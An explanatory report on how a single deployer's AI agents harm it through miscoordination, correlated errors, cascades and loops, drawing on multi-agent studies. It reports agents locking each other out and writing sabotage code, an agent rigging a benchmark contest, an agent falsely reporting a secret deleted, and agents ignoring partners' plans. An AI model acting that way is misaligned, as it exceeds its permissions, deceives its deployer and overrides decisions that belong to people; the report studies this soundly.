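# Accidental harm from coordinated AI agents deployed by one party

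## How a deployer can be harmed by its own agents

An organisation that runs many AI agents, vehicles or drones can suffer a loss from the way they act together, even if each does its own job properly and no attacker or rival is involved. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on a small scale in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one language model on the American rule for making way for an emergency vehicle (move right) and another on the Indian rule (move left), then put both in the same simulated traffic. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. If a taxi company ran both models on one street, its cars could block an ambulance even though each followed the rule it had learned, and the company would have to answer for the delay.

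The researchers set up that clash deliberately, using models that were already old in 2025. The experiment therefore shows that such a clash can happen, but not how often.

### One deployer, many agents

In this report, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes, decides and acts with some independence. In most recent cases, it is a language model with software tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. Vehicles, drones and automated processes also count. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, covers only language models but notes that self-driving cars and rule-based automation follow the same loop of planning, acting and observing.

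The deployer is the one organisation that configures, runs and answers for all the agents in a case. Its fleet is all the agents it runs together, whether software or machines. Fleets can be very large. Business Today's article *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on the busiest internal platform of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made that month, so a fault that occurs once in a million decisions would have occurred more than a thousand times.

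Hammond and colleagues list three reasons for a deployer to use many agents rather than one: parts of a task may have to happen in different places at the same time, a single agent in charge of everything may face an intractable problem, and a spare agent may succeed where another fails. The last reason assumes that the spare fails on different occasions from the first agent, which becomes a problem later in this report.

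Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by who controls the agents, which matters a good deal for what can go wrong. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as with a help desk that staff use for password resets. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared setting with agreed rules, as when a purchasing agent bargains with a supplier's agent under a standing contract. In open environments, agents interact with unknown parties on the public internet, and no central authority oversees either side.

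The harms discussed here occur under singular governance, where one deployer can inspect, change or stop any agent in the fleet. Nobody intends the harm, and no outsider attacks. This excludes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or database to hijack an agent, as well as price wars and collusion between companies. Substantial risk remains because full control of each agent does not guarantee control of what the agents do together, and the deployer is responsible for any harm that results.

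The edges of this setting need some care:

- Many companies rent their agents from a supplier. Reid and colleagues treat the company and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent, so the case stays under singular governance.
- A customer may send an AI agent of their own to a company's service desk. The company then no longer governs every agent in the system, even if its staff still think of the desk as an in-house tool.
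- Two departments of one company may each run agents that meet. Reid and colleagues allow a department or even a team to count as a separate authority, which would make this federated. The plain-language summary that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) published under the same title puts any system entirely for internal use in the singular tier. The summary's reading fits better here, since the loss lands on the same company whichever department caused it.

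### Three routes to a loss

Miscoordination occurs when agents serving the same deployer act in incompatible ways. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a flight without specifying the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so the company pays for a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

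Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination more strictly, as a failure in which agents have a "mutual and clear objective" and identical preferences over outcomes but cannot align their behaviour to reach that objective. If the agents want different things, the failure is conflict; if they cooperate where they ought to compete, it is collusion. They think the most likely real setting for miscoordination is a single principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) deploying several agents on one task. But one deployer's agents often do not share a goal in this strict sense. For example, a deployer might tell one agent to cut storage costs and another to keep every record, forgetting that these goals conflict. The wider definition includes such cases because the same organisation set both goals and is harmed when they clash.

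Correlated error means that agents make the same mistake together more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Suppose a firm pays an invoice only when three agents approve it, and all three run on the same model. If that model misreads a date format, all three agents approve the wrong payment. Reid and colleagues argue that a human workforce has no real counterpart to this, because every agent started from a flawed specification has the same flaw. A related problem is common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables several units at once. For example, a network outage can disable every vehicle in a fleet that depends on that network.

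Misidentification occurs when an agent mistakes something on its own side for an enemy, an intruder or an obstacle. Anthropic ordered three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Bai (2026) reports in *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice* that the agents treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and then locked each other out of the system. When weapons are involved, the result is friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces, which military sources also call fratricide.

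Real cases often combine these routes, and Anthropic's experiment combined all of them. The failure began as miscoordination, because the three agents could not all carry out their orders. It became misidentification when each agent mistook the others for saboteurs. The error was also correlated, because every model Anthropic tried reached the same wrong conclusion about the other agents. In some runs, however, the agents later worked out that their orders conflicted and agreed to a truce.

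The literature on AI agents covers these routes unevenly. Gradient Institute's earlier report, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, deals only with agents whose configuration one organisation controls, and it lists six ways for them to fail:

- errors that spread from agent to agent;
- messages that lose or distort information;
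- shared weaknesses among agents on similar models;
- a tendency to agree with the group;
- wrong assumptions about what other agents know or want;
- goals that are sensible for each agent and bad for the whole.

That list clearly includes miscoordination and correlated error, but it has no separate entry for misidentification. The closest entry is the one about wrong assumptions. Perhaps this is because misidentification does little harm while agents only exchange text. It becomes serious once they can delete accounts, move vehicles or fire weapons.

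### What the deployer loses

Most obviously, agents can destroy their deployer's data and equipment or cause outages in the service its customers pay for. Agents that control machines can also injure the deployer's staff, and those that control weapons can kill its soldiers or allies.

Wasted money is easier to overlook, because nothing visibly breaks. In mid-2025, several agents were organising an event together in the AI Village, a public experiment in which one operator runs models from different companies. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, a second created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list had existed, although humans repeatedly told them it had not. According to Reid and colleagues, every agent had spent more than eight hours on the search when a person stepped in to end it, and a business would have had to pay for that time.

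A deployer can also suffer losses through third parties. A customer or passer-by may sue, an insurer may raise its premiums, or a regulator may suspend the permit a fleet needs to operate. A deployer that counts only the damage to its own property will therefore underestimate what a failure costs it, possibly by a lot. Harm to outsiders is included here only for the losses it causes the deployer. This limit doesn't imply that the deployer's losses matter more, since a pedestrian's broken leg is plainly worse for the pedestrian than for the company.

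### Why safe agents need not make a safe group

Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". One case of safe agents forming an unsafe collection is enough to prove this, and the two driving models are such a case. Explaining why even good tests of individual agents miss the problem takes longer.

Agents with a common goal can miscoordinate because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, the goal may have many good solutions that do not fit together. A designer therefore has no guarantee of how well an agent will do with unfamiliar partners. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Suppose two cars score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they differ. An agent that keeps left gets full marks in every test against others that keep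 left, and an agent that keeps right does equally well with others that keep right. If the two meet on one road they score 0, a failure that could not be predicted from either agent's test results.

Shared supplies create a similar gap. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies language-model agents that draw on one reserve, where withdrawals that each meet one agent's current need together leave too little for everyone. It adds that evaluators cannot always find such failures by examining agents in isolation. In a hypothetical example, if the reserve holds 100 units and ten agents each request their permitted 15, every agent passes its own test, but the requests total 150.

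When agents' errors are correlated, estimating the fleet's risk requires knowing how often agents are wrong at the same time, but a test of one agent measures only how often that agent is wrong. A single-agent test also cannot reveal misidentification, in which an agent mistakes another of the deployer's agents for an intruder.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, summarises a study in which Cemri and colleagues labelled the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. In one breakdown, about 37% of the failures arose between the agents rather than inside any one of them, through lost context or conflicting assumptions. About 42% came from the system's specification and design, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. Both kinds of failure are the deployer's problem, and the deployer writes the specification and design itself. However,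 these are shares of the failures on test tasks, and most of those failures would have done a business little harm. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) also found a problem with groups of agents, which pursued a business goal more effectively than single agents but kept less well to what their designers intended.

Hammond and colleagues reasonably expect miscoordination in particular to decrease as agents get better at communicating. Agents with the same goal have no reason to lie, so one can announce its plan and the rest can follow. But they must first notice that there is something to coordinate. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) observes that agents can work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a defined request and reply. They struggle when they have to deal with each other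 as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy, and the paper warns that in those cases harmless quirks of single agents might compound into outcomes nobody wants.

The obvious remedy is to test the whole group together, but this takes many tests. The number of possible pairs alone grows from 6 among four agents to 4,950 among a hundred, and testers have to repeat each test because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Reid and colleagues conclude that existing methods rely on simplified simulations, and that there is a wide gap between what testers examine and what happens after deployment.

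### How much evidence there is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its section on reliability describes errors that spread between agents and correlated failures among agents that share a base model, but adds that "Empirical evidence for such failures in deployed systems remains limited". The report came out in February 2026, and in August Reid and colleagues still called real-world data on agent failures scarce.

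Evidence of these failures is scarce partly because organisations rarely connect their agents on purpose. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly ran separate agents, or passed a task down a line in which only one agent was active at a time. The main exceptions were coding tools that start several workers in parallel and agents that happen to interact through a shared document or calendar. Public incident databases also record a failure only once it is public, and a company has little to gain from publicising how its own software cost it money. The scarce evidence therefore doesn't show whether such failures are rare or common.

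Records of older automation fill some of the gap. Companies and armed forces have run fleets of automated processes, vehicles and weapons for decades, and some of their failures led to investigation reports that give times, causes and costs. These cases are relevant because, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, none of the failure modes in its report are entirely new, though agents make them faster and larger and leave people fewer chances to step in. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether work on conventional software and earlier forms of AI applies to agents built on language models. Both views can be right, because an old outage is good evidence of how a fault in one process becomes a loss for the whole company but doesn't reliably show how often a language-model agent will cause such a fault. The description of each case below therefore includes how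 much AI was involved, which in some cases was none.

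## Coding agents that work against each other in a shared codebase

Coding tools are among the few products that routinely run several agents at once, which makes software a good place to measure miscoordination. The agents share a codebase, the set of files that makes up a program, and keep it in a repository, which stores the main version and every change to it. Each agent edits its own copy, then opens a pull request, a proposal to add its edits to the main version. The edits take effect when an agent or a person merges the request. If two agents have changed the same lines differently, the changes conflict, and the merge stops until someone reconciles the two versions or discards one. Human programmers often run into conflicts and resolve most of them, so a few conflicts among agents would be no cause for concern.

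### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic ran the experiment with five of its models: the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, along with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, and Sonnet 5, its newest at the time.

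One measure of coordination was the share of pull requests that the group had merged by the end. A group could score well on this by having every agent keep to its own files, so Anthropic also measured how much code the agents shared. An agent's code-sharing score is the average proportion of its files that other agents wrote, with each file weighted by the proportion p that the agent wrote itself. This equals the sum of p(1 − p) over its files, divided by the sum of p. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.09 + 0.09) / 1 = 0.18. An agent scores 0 if it wrote all of every file it worked on, and close to 1 if it mostly made small additions to other agents' files.

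In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but very few were merged into the main version. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Larger groups merged a smaller fraction of their requests than small groups did, and the drop was steepest for these two models. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but the typical agent wrote almost everything in its files itself. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its requests while also sharing a fair amount of code, though its sharing was high only compared with the other models.

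For a deployer, the main harm in the older models' result is wasted money. Eighty agents working for 12 hours use 960 agent-hours, and if most of their requests are never merged, most of the spending is lost. Keeping to separate files is cheaper, but it only postpones the problem if the parts of the program have to fit together later. Neither measure is good evidence of the game's quality. Every group produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace unsuited to human players. A high merge rate could also mean that nobody checked the requests carefully.

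Telling the agents how to organise themselves made little difference. The games were poor whether the instructions asked the agents to form their own teams, prescribed the teams (core programming, artistic direction, play testing and so on), or made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

Agents did much better on a task where they didn't depend on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, and with Mythos Preview they found 266. Within the core code of each project, the agents used about as much computing per flaw as agents searching alone. If one agent missed a flaw, the others could still find theirs.

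### The same model, better organised

Opus 4.6 left hundreds of requests unmerged in the game, yet earlier in 2026 it had completed a harder project with several agents working in parallel. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They wrote about 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents usually resolved them.

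The agents got in each other's way when they reached the kernel. Until then there had been hundreds of separate failing tests, so each agent could pick a different one. The kernel was one enormous task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have. Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established one. If the kernel then failed, the bug had to involve the files in that selection, so different agents could work on different bugs.

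Carlini also gave the agents tests with a clear right answer, which a fantasy game doesn't have, and a way to claim tasks. His group was smaller. His project is evidence that poor coordination isn't a fixed property of a model, but it doesn't show which of these conditions mattered most, because he didn't vary them one at a time.

Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produced slower code than GCC did with all optimisations off, and late in the project new features often broke old ones. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a fairly kind assessment from an outside expert, the compiler designer Chris Lattner, who compared it to "a competent textbook implementation".

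### Pairs that do worse than one agent

Neither Anthropic's game nor Carlini's compiler included a comparison in which a single agent attempted the same work, so it is hard to tell coordination trouble from a task that was too difficult. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task consists of two new features that are compatible but usually need changes to overlapping code. In the paired setting, two agents each build one feature in their own copy of the code and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the copies and run the tests for both features. In the solo setting, one agent builds both features.

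The project's own results page (CooperBench, 2026) reported a rerun in May with the newer GPT-5.5. This time the paired agents could also exchange code through a shared repository.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that didn't know about each other. Their tasks imitate requests from separate developers. Some require the two agents to agree on an interface, the form in which one piece of code calls another. In others, the obvious solutions clash. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants it in descending order, so each agent rewrites the same line. A single rewrite could satisfy both developers, and the researchers checked that every clashing pair had such a solution.

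| Test | Model | One agent, both tasks | Two agents, one task each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Khatua and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| CooperBench, May rerun | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% |
| Mediratta and colleagues, common interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| Mediratta and colleagues, clashing solutions | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |

On the clashing tasks, the pair also used 17% more computing than the single agent, so a deployer would have paid more for about a quarter as many successes. In 58% of the failures on such tasks across the parallel settings, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of combining the two passed both sets of tests, so checking each agent's work separately would have missed the problem.

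In the original CooperBench results, Khatua and colleagues put the loss from working in pairs at 30% in one place, 41% in another and about 50% for the leading models in a third, partly because they calculate it in different ways. By raw count, GPT-5 solved 42% fewer tasks as a pair than alone. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of working rules that teams of agents develop for themselves, later excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If no agent could pass those tasks, they lowered the solo and paired scores alike and hardly affected the ratio between them.

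Splitting the work, which is awkward for people too, might cause part of any such loss. In the October 2026 conference version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature when working alone.

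Letting the agents talk did little to raise their success rate. In CooperBench they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't make them more successful. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what to build. In one failed run, two agents correctly divided up the lines of a file but never discussed the values their code should use. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to agents that ignored their partner's plan after being given it, 32% to agents that broke promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In the tests by Mediratta and colleagues, telling Opus 4.8 that another agent was at work raised its success on clashing tasks from 16% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agents exchanged messages through a shared file, the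 rate was 20 to 22%. Having them take turns raised it to 54%, but sacrificed the speed that deployers gain by running agents in parallel.

In the May rerun, the pair was only five percentage points behind the single agent, which suggests that the gap can become small. The model, the software around it and the means of sharing code had all changed since January, so it isn't clear which of them narrowed the gap. Some of the remaining failures were new. In 32% of the pairs, the agents copied each other's work until both had the same version, which often contained only one of the two features.

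A more structured team, in which a lead agent combined both pieces of work, reached 61% in the rerun, beating the single agent. Anthropic found that appointing a chief executive made little difference, but it changed only the instructions, and its chief executive had 79 colleagues. The lead in CooperBench had one colleague, a shared task list, a shared notepad and the specific job of producing one combined version. Giving an agent a title in a prompt probably does little unless the agent also has to combine the work.

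*TeamBench* (2026), which enforces separate roles, is further evidence that teams do not always do worse than single agents. Among its 13 models, those that did badly alone often improved in a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rose by 20 percentage points. Stronger models improved little or did worse. Opus 4.7, the best of them, went from 35.6% alone to 37.8% in a team.

Larger groups seem to do worse. On 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brings another feature that can fail, some of this drop would happen even without interference between agents. If features fail independently and two both work 68.6% of the time, each works about 83% of the time, so all three would work 57% of the time and all four 47%. The actual results were clearly worse, so the extra agents probably got in each other's way, though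 46 tasks are too few to show how much.

### Three orders for one backend

Unlike the agents in these tests, the three agents in the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier could not all succeed, because each was told to rewrite the same Python backend in a different language. A backend is the part of a web service that runs on the server. The agents in each run were copies of one model, and Anthropic didn't tell any of them about the others. They worked from separate virtual machines on a fourth machine that held the backend. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

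Once the agents mistook each other for saboteurs, they damaged each other's work, protected their own and in some cases disguised what they were doing. Anthropic describes the programs they wrote to do this as increasingly aggressive malware.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all but one agent gave up and refused to escalate. A run counted as a truce if all the agents agreed to stand down or agreed on another way to end the conflict. The remaining runs never settled.

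Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or didn't settle, and each of these models left dozens of conflicts unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Anthropic thinks the older models did worst because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents might be trying to do.

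The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, agents on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview first locked the others out and only later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic notes that models better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action sooner. An hour-long lockout on a company's live service could disrupt customers even if the agents apologised and cleaned up afterwards.

Agents can also reach a truce by deciding something their deployer should decide. In many truces the agents explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene, which is what a deployer would want. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. One agent, working in Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then dropped their orders. The company would have ended up with a working backend, but its agents would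 have chosen the language through a slightly rigged contest.

### How far the company analogy goes

Such orders could easily come from inside one company. Suppose the payments team wants the backend in Go because its staff know that language, while the infrastructure team wants it in Rust because Rust is fast. Each team sets an agent to work without asking the other. Both orders are legitimate, and the conflict requires only an ordinary lapse in communication.

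Anthropic made the conflict harsher than this in two ways. First, the agents had wide privileges on the shared machine, enough to remove each other's access. Many companies would give a coding agent much less, and an agent that can't change anyone's permissions can't lock anyone out, although it can still overwrite their work. Second, the orders were impossible to reconcile, since a backend can't be converted wholly into both Go and Rust. Real teams' requests often clash in ways that a little thought can resolve, like the two sorting requests.

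Mediratta and colleagues gave agents orders that clashed but could be reconciled, and had them work on separate copies of the code. The agents mostly produced two halves that each worked but didn't fit together, which wastes the deployer's time and computing but doesn't bring down a service. Anthropic's experiment differed in both the agents' privileges and their orders, so comparing the two experiments doesn't reveal which difference turns ordinary breakage into sabotage. The obvious test is to repeat Anthropic's experiment with narrower privileges.

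Anthropic says a behaviour it observed in real-world deployment inspired the test, but it doesn't disclose what the behaviour was, where it happened or whether it caused any harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what these models do under such orders, but very weak evidence of how often companies face the problem.

### Colleagues taken for saboteurs

The agents' suspicion of each other was mistaken but not absurd. An agent that doesn't know other agents are working in the same codebase sees only that someone keeps undoing its work, and on a real server that could be an intruder. But the agents weren't inclined to check before acting.

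Misidentification is only part of the explanation. In one run, an agent on Mythos Preview noted that revoking the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but considered it anyway because endless fighting would leave the service unusable. An agent that recognises its colleagues may still harm them if it prioritises finishing its own task, so telling agents who else is on the system may not be enough to prevent harm.

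*What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, describes a similar case in the AI Village. Agents built a game together while a secret daily die roll could make any of them a saboteur. An agent on a DeepSeek model wrongly decided that badly indented code from GPT-5 contained a hidden message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also voted out another agent after a technical failure. The next day an administrator explained that the failure had been genuine. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that the expelled agent had made a false claim.

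These agents had reason to be suspicious, since the rules allowed sabotage. The case is more useful as a warning that a false accusation can continue even after a person intervenes, as it did here, which a deployer might not expect.

Agents can also undo each other's work without any hostility. Mediratta and colleagues had agents take turns on the same code and showed some of them the history of earlier edits. The second agent overwrote the first one's work in 30% of handoffs when it could see the history, compared with 15% when it couldn't. The transcripts suggest that agents compared the earlier edits with their own instructions, saw that they didn't match, and replaced them as failed attempts at their own task. Without the history, agents sometimes took the same code to be part of the existing program and built on it.

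Khatua and colleagues offer a possible reason why agents find it hard to trust each other. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent working in a separate copy of the code can't see its partner's edits, so it has to rely on the partner's description of them. The researchers didn't test this hypothesis by training a model differently.

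Du and colleagues relay a case from actual research work, described by the AI company Prime Intellect, in which an agent on GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected its subagents, the helper agents under it, of interfering. In response, it gave its research advisors read-only instructions. This was a much milder reaction than a lockout, and a sensible one if the suspicion was correct.

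## Errors and endless loops passed from agent to agent

When agents accept each other's messages too readily, a mistake can spread far before anyone notices it, whereas overwriting each other's code usually causes a conflict that someone notices. Two agents can also keep replying to each other long after they have anything useful to say. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents for two weeks in conditions where both problems could occur.

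### Six agents with email and their own machines

The researchers ran six agents on a live system in their laboratory. Each agent worked day and night on its own virtual machine, with 20 gigabytes of storage and almost no limits on the commands it could run. The agents had email accounts, used the chat service Discord to message people and each other, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. The open-source program OpenClaw connected the models to these tools. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

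Twenty AI researchers then tried to make the agents fail, to show that certain failures were possible rather than to measure how often they occur. Most of the eleven cases Shapira and colleagues describe in detail required a tester to lie to an agent or pressure it, so only part of the study is relevant to accidents.

The longest failure was a conversation between two of the Kimi agents, Ash and Flux, that lasted at least nine days. Earlier, the agents had seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. This false alarm gave the researchers the idea of creating a real loop. A tester who didn't own the agents told each of them to answer everything the other wrote with a comment and a new question. During the exchange, Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked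 for, and Flux scheduled a job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely.

By the time the researchers wrote this up, the loop had used about 60,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Anthropic's 45 agents used 450 times as many, 27 million, in their search for security flaws. At fewer than 300 tokens an hour, the loop would add very little to a company's bill, but two agents that answered each other every few seconds could cost far more.

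A tester started this loop on purpose, but a deployer could give a similar instruction by mistake. For example, a company might tell its sales agent and its stock agent to answer every message and end each answer with a question. Once one agent writes to the other, nothing in their instructions tells them when to stop.

Two other tests were more like accidents, because the requests sounded ordinary. In one, the tester asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the tester asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a bigger version.

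In the other test, Ash only had to compare notes with Flux about recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages in the channel for messages from a second copy of itself, and publicly posted its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but didn't step in, and Flux took about six minutes to work it out. If a company's agent did this with confidential code, it would leak the code without any attacker being involved.

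The damage to email systems did require a hostile tester. She disabled a mail server by sending more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. She also pressed the agent Ash to delete a confidential email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email set-up, which its owner then had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the mailbox. For an ordinary deployer, the false report is more worrying than the damage, because any agent or person who relied on it would be working from false information.

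Loops also occur outside laboratories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) refers to a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents in production overran their token limits, exhausted their budgets, retried without limit or got stuck in runaway loops. The total combines these failures, so it doesn't show how common loops between agents are.

When a planning agent and an executing agent get stuck together, the deployer also has to find out which one to fix. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) proposes a sensible test. The planner is at fault if it keeps issuing the same command despite repeated error messages, while the executor is at fault if the planner keeps trying new approaches and the executor fails at all of them.

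### How a cascade forms

A loop at least produces activity that someone might notice. A cascade can look like normal work from start to finish. Suppose a manufacturer has three agents that reorder parts:

1. The stock agent makes an error. It reads 40 boxes of parts as 40 parts.
2. It hands the result on in free text: "Only 40 left." The message doesn't include the stock record or any sign of doubt.
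3. The purchasing agent fills the gaps with assumptions. It takes the number to be current and to cover every warehouse, so it orders 2,000 parts.
4. The approving agent compares the order with the purchasing agent's request, which it matches. Nobody goes back to the stock record or to the original instruction, which was to keep a month's supply.

Each agent after the first acted reasonably on what it had received. The AI Village agents went through a similar sequence in their long search for an invented contact list, where an empty file served as the confirming document.

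Free-text messages between agents are a weak point because they leave things out. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, whereas agents in a group have to compress what they know into messages. The receiver usually can't tell whether the sender checked a number or guessed it. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

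*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured how an error spreads by planting one in the first agent's instructions and tracking the share of agents that adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the share rose step by step. An agent that hears the error from several colleagues is more likely to adopt it, because each repetition is another chance to accept it. For example, if each colleague who has adopted the error has an independent 30% chance of passing it on, one colleague convinces the agent 30% of the time and three convince it 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents produce errors on their own.

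How soon anyone notices an error depends on the work. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do well in software partly because errors there surface quickly and a program can check the output. Legal work needs a qualified person to check it, and a long-range plan has no correct answer to check against, so early errors can compound. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that most failures in its tests of multi-agent systems were errors of meaning that triggered no error message. A deployer who watches only for crashes would record such runs as successes.

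### Ten steps at 95 percent

A job with n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, succeeds with probability pⁿ if failures are independent and uncorrected. A ten-step job whose steps each succeed 95% of the time therefore succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole job to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

If a checker catches and repairs 80% of the errors at each step, only 1% of steps go wrong and the job succeeds 90% of the time. Failures may also not be independent. If difficult jobs tend to cause errors at several steps, the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer jobs, and more than 60% of jobs finish without any.

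The same arithmetic applies to one agent that does all ten steps itself, so it isn't an argument against using several agents. Handing work over increases the risk only if it makes a step less likely to succeed or makes an error harder to notice. The first effect is easy to overlook in testing, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time with a complete, accurate brief may do worse with another agent's summary.

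The 60% figure also leaves out how much each failure costs. In the parts example, a stock agent that misreads the count could lead the company to buy thousands of parts it doesn't need, while an error in the final confirmation email might cost almost nothing.

### Counting failures between agents

Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure by reading the records of the runs, without starting from a fixed list. The people who labelled the failures agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team attributed about 37% of failures to what happens between agents and 21% to checking, with others due to specification.

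*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same categories and attributes 32.3% of failures to problems between agents. It presents the figures as results from its own agents, but they appear to come from a later edition of the Cemri study. Agents that went ahead without asking for clarification account for 6.8% of failures, and agents that approved faulty output account for 9.1%. Both kinds of failure occur in the parts example.

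These shares are less exact than their decimals suggest. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure because several causes often interact. The parts order could count as a misreading, a poor handoff or a missing check, but a study that allows only one label would record only one of these.

Labellers also miss failures. *MASIF* (2026) combined 1,048 runs from Cemri and colleagues' published collection with 780 new ones, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark what the paper calls implicit failures. Two people then checked 45 of the runs and found 21 more failures in 11 of them, but only five of the 21 were on both people's lists. The count also varied widely between systems. One had 383 implicit failures in 165 runs on general assistant tasks, while another had one in 42 runs on multiple-choice questions. A deployer therefore can't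 expect a published benchmark's failure rate to hold for its own agents.

Both of those systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors per step, but companies also give them longer jobs, so the shares from those systems are a poor guide to the current ones.

### With and without a coordinator

Kim and colleagues made the most careful comparison of ways to organise a group of agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and crafting objects in the game Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same tools and overall limit on steps. In the "independent" arrangement, agents worked without contact, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" arrangement, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results before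 combining them. The researchers also tested a debate among equals, a mixture of coordinator and debate, and a single agent.

They report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents, but only 4.4 with a coordinator. These factors are estimates of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. For example, a single agent completed 46.6% of tasks on average and independent agents 37.0%, so the failure rate rose from 53.4% to 63.0%, a factor of 1.18.

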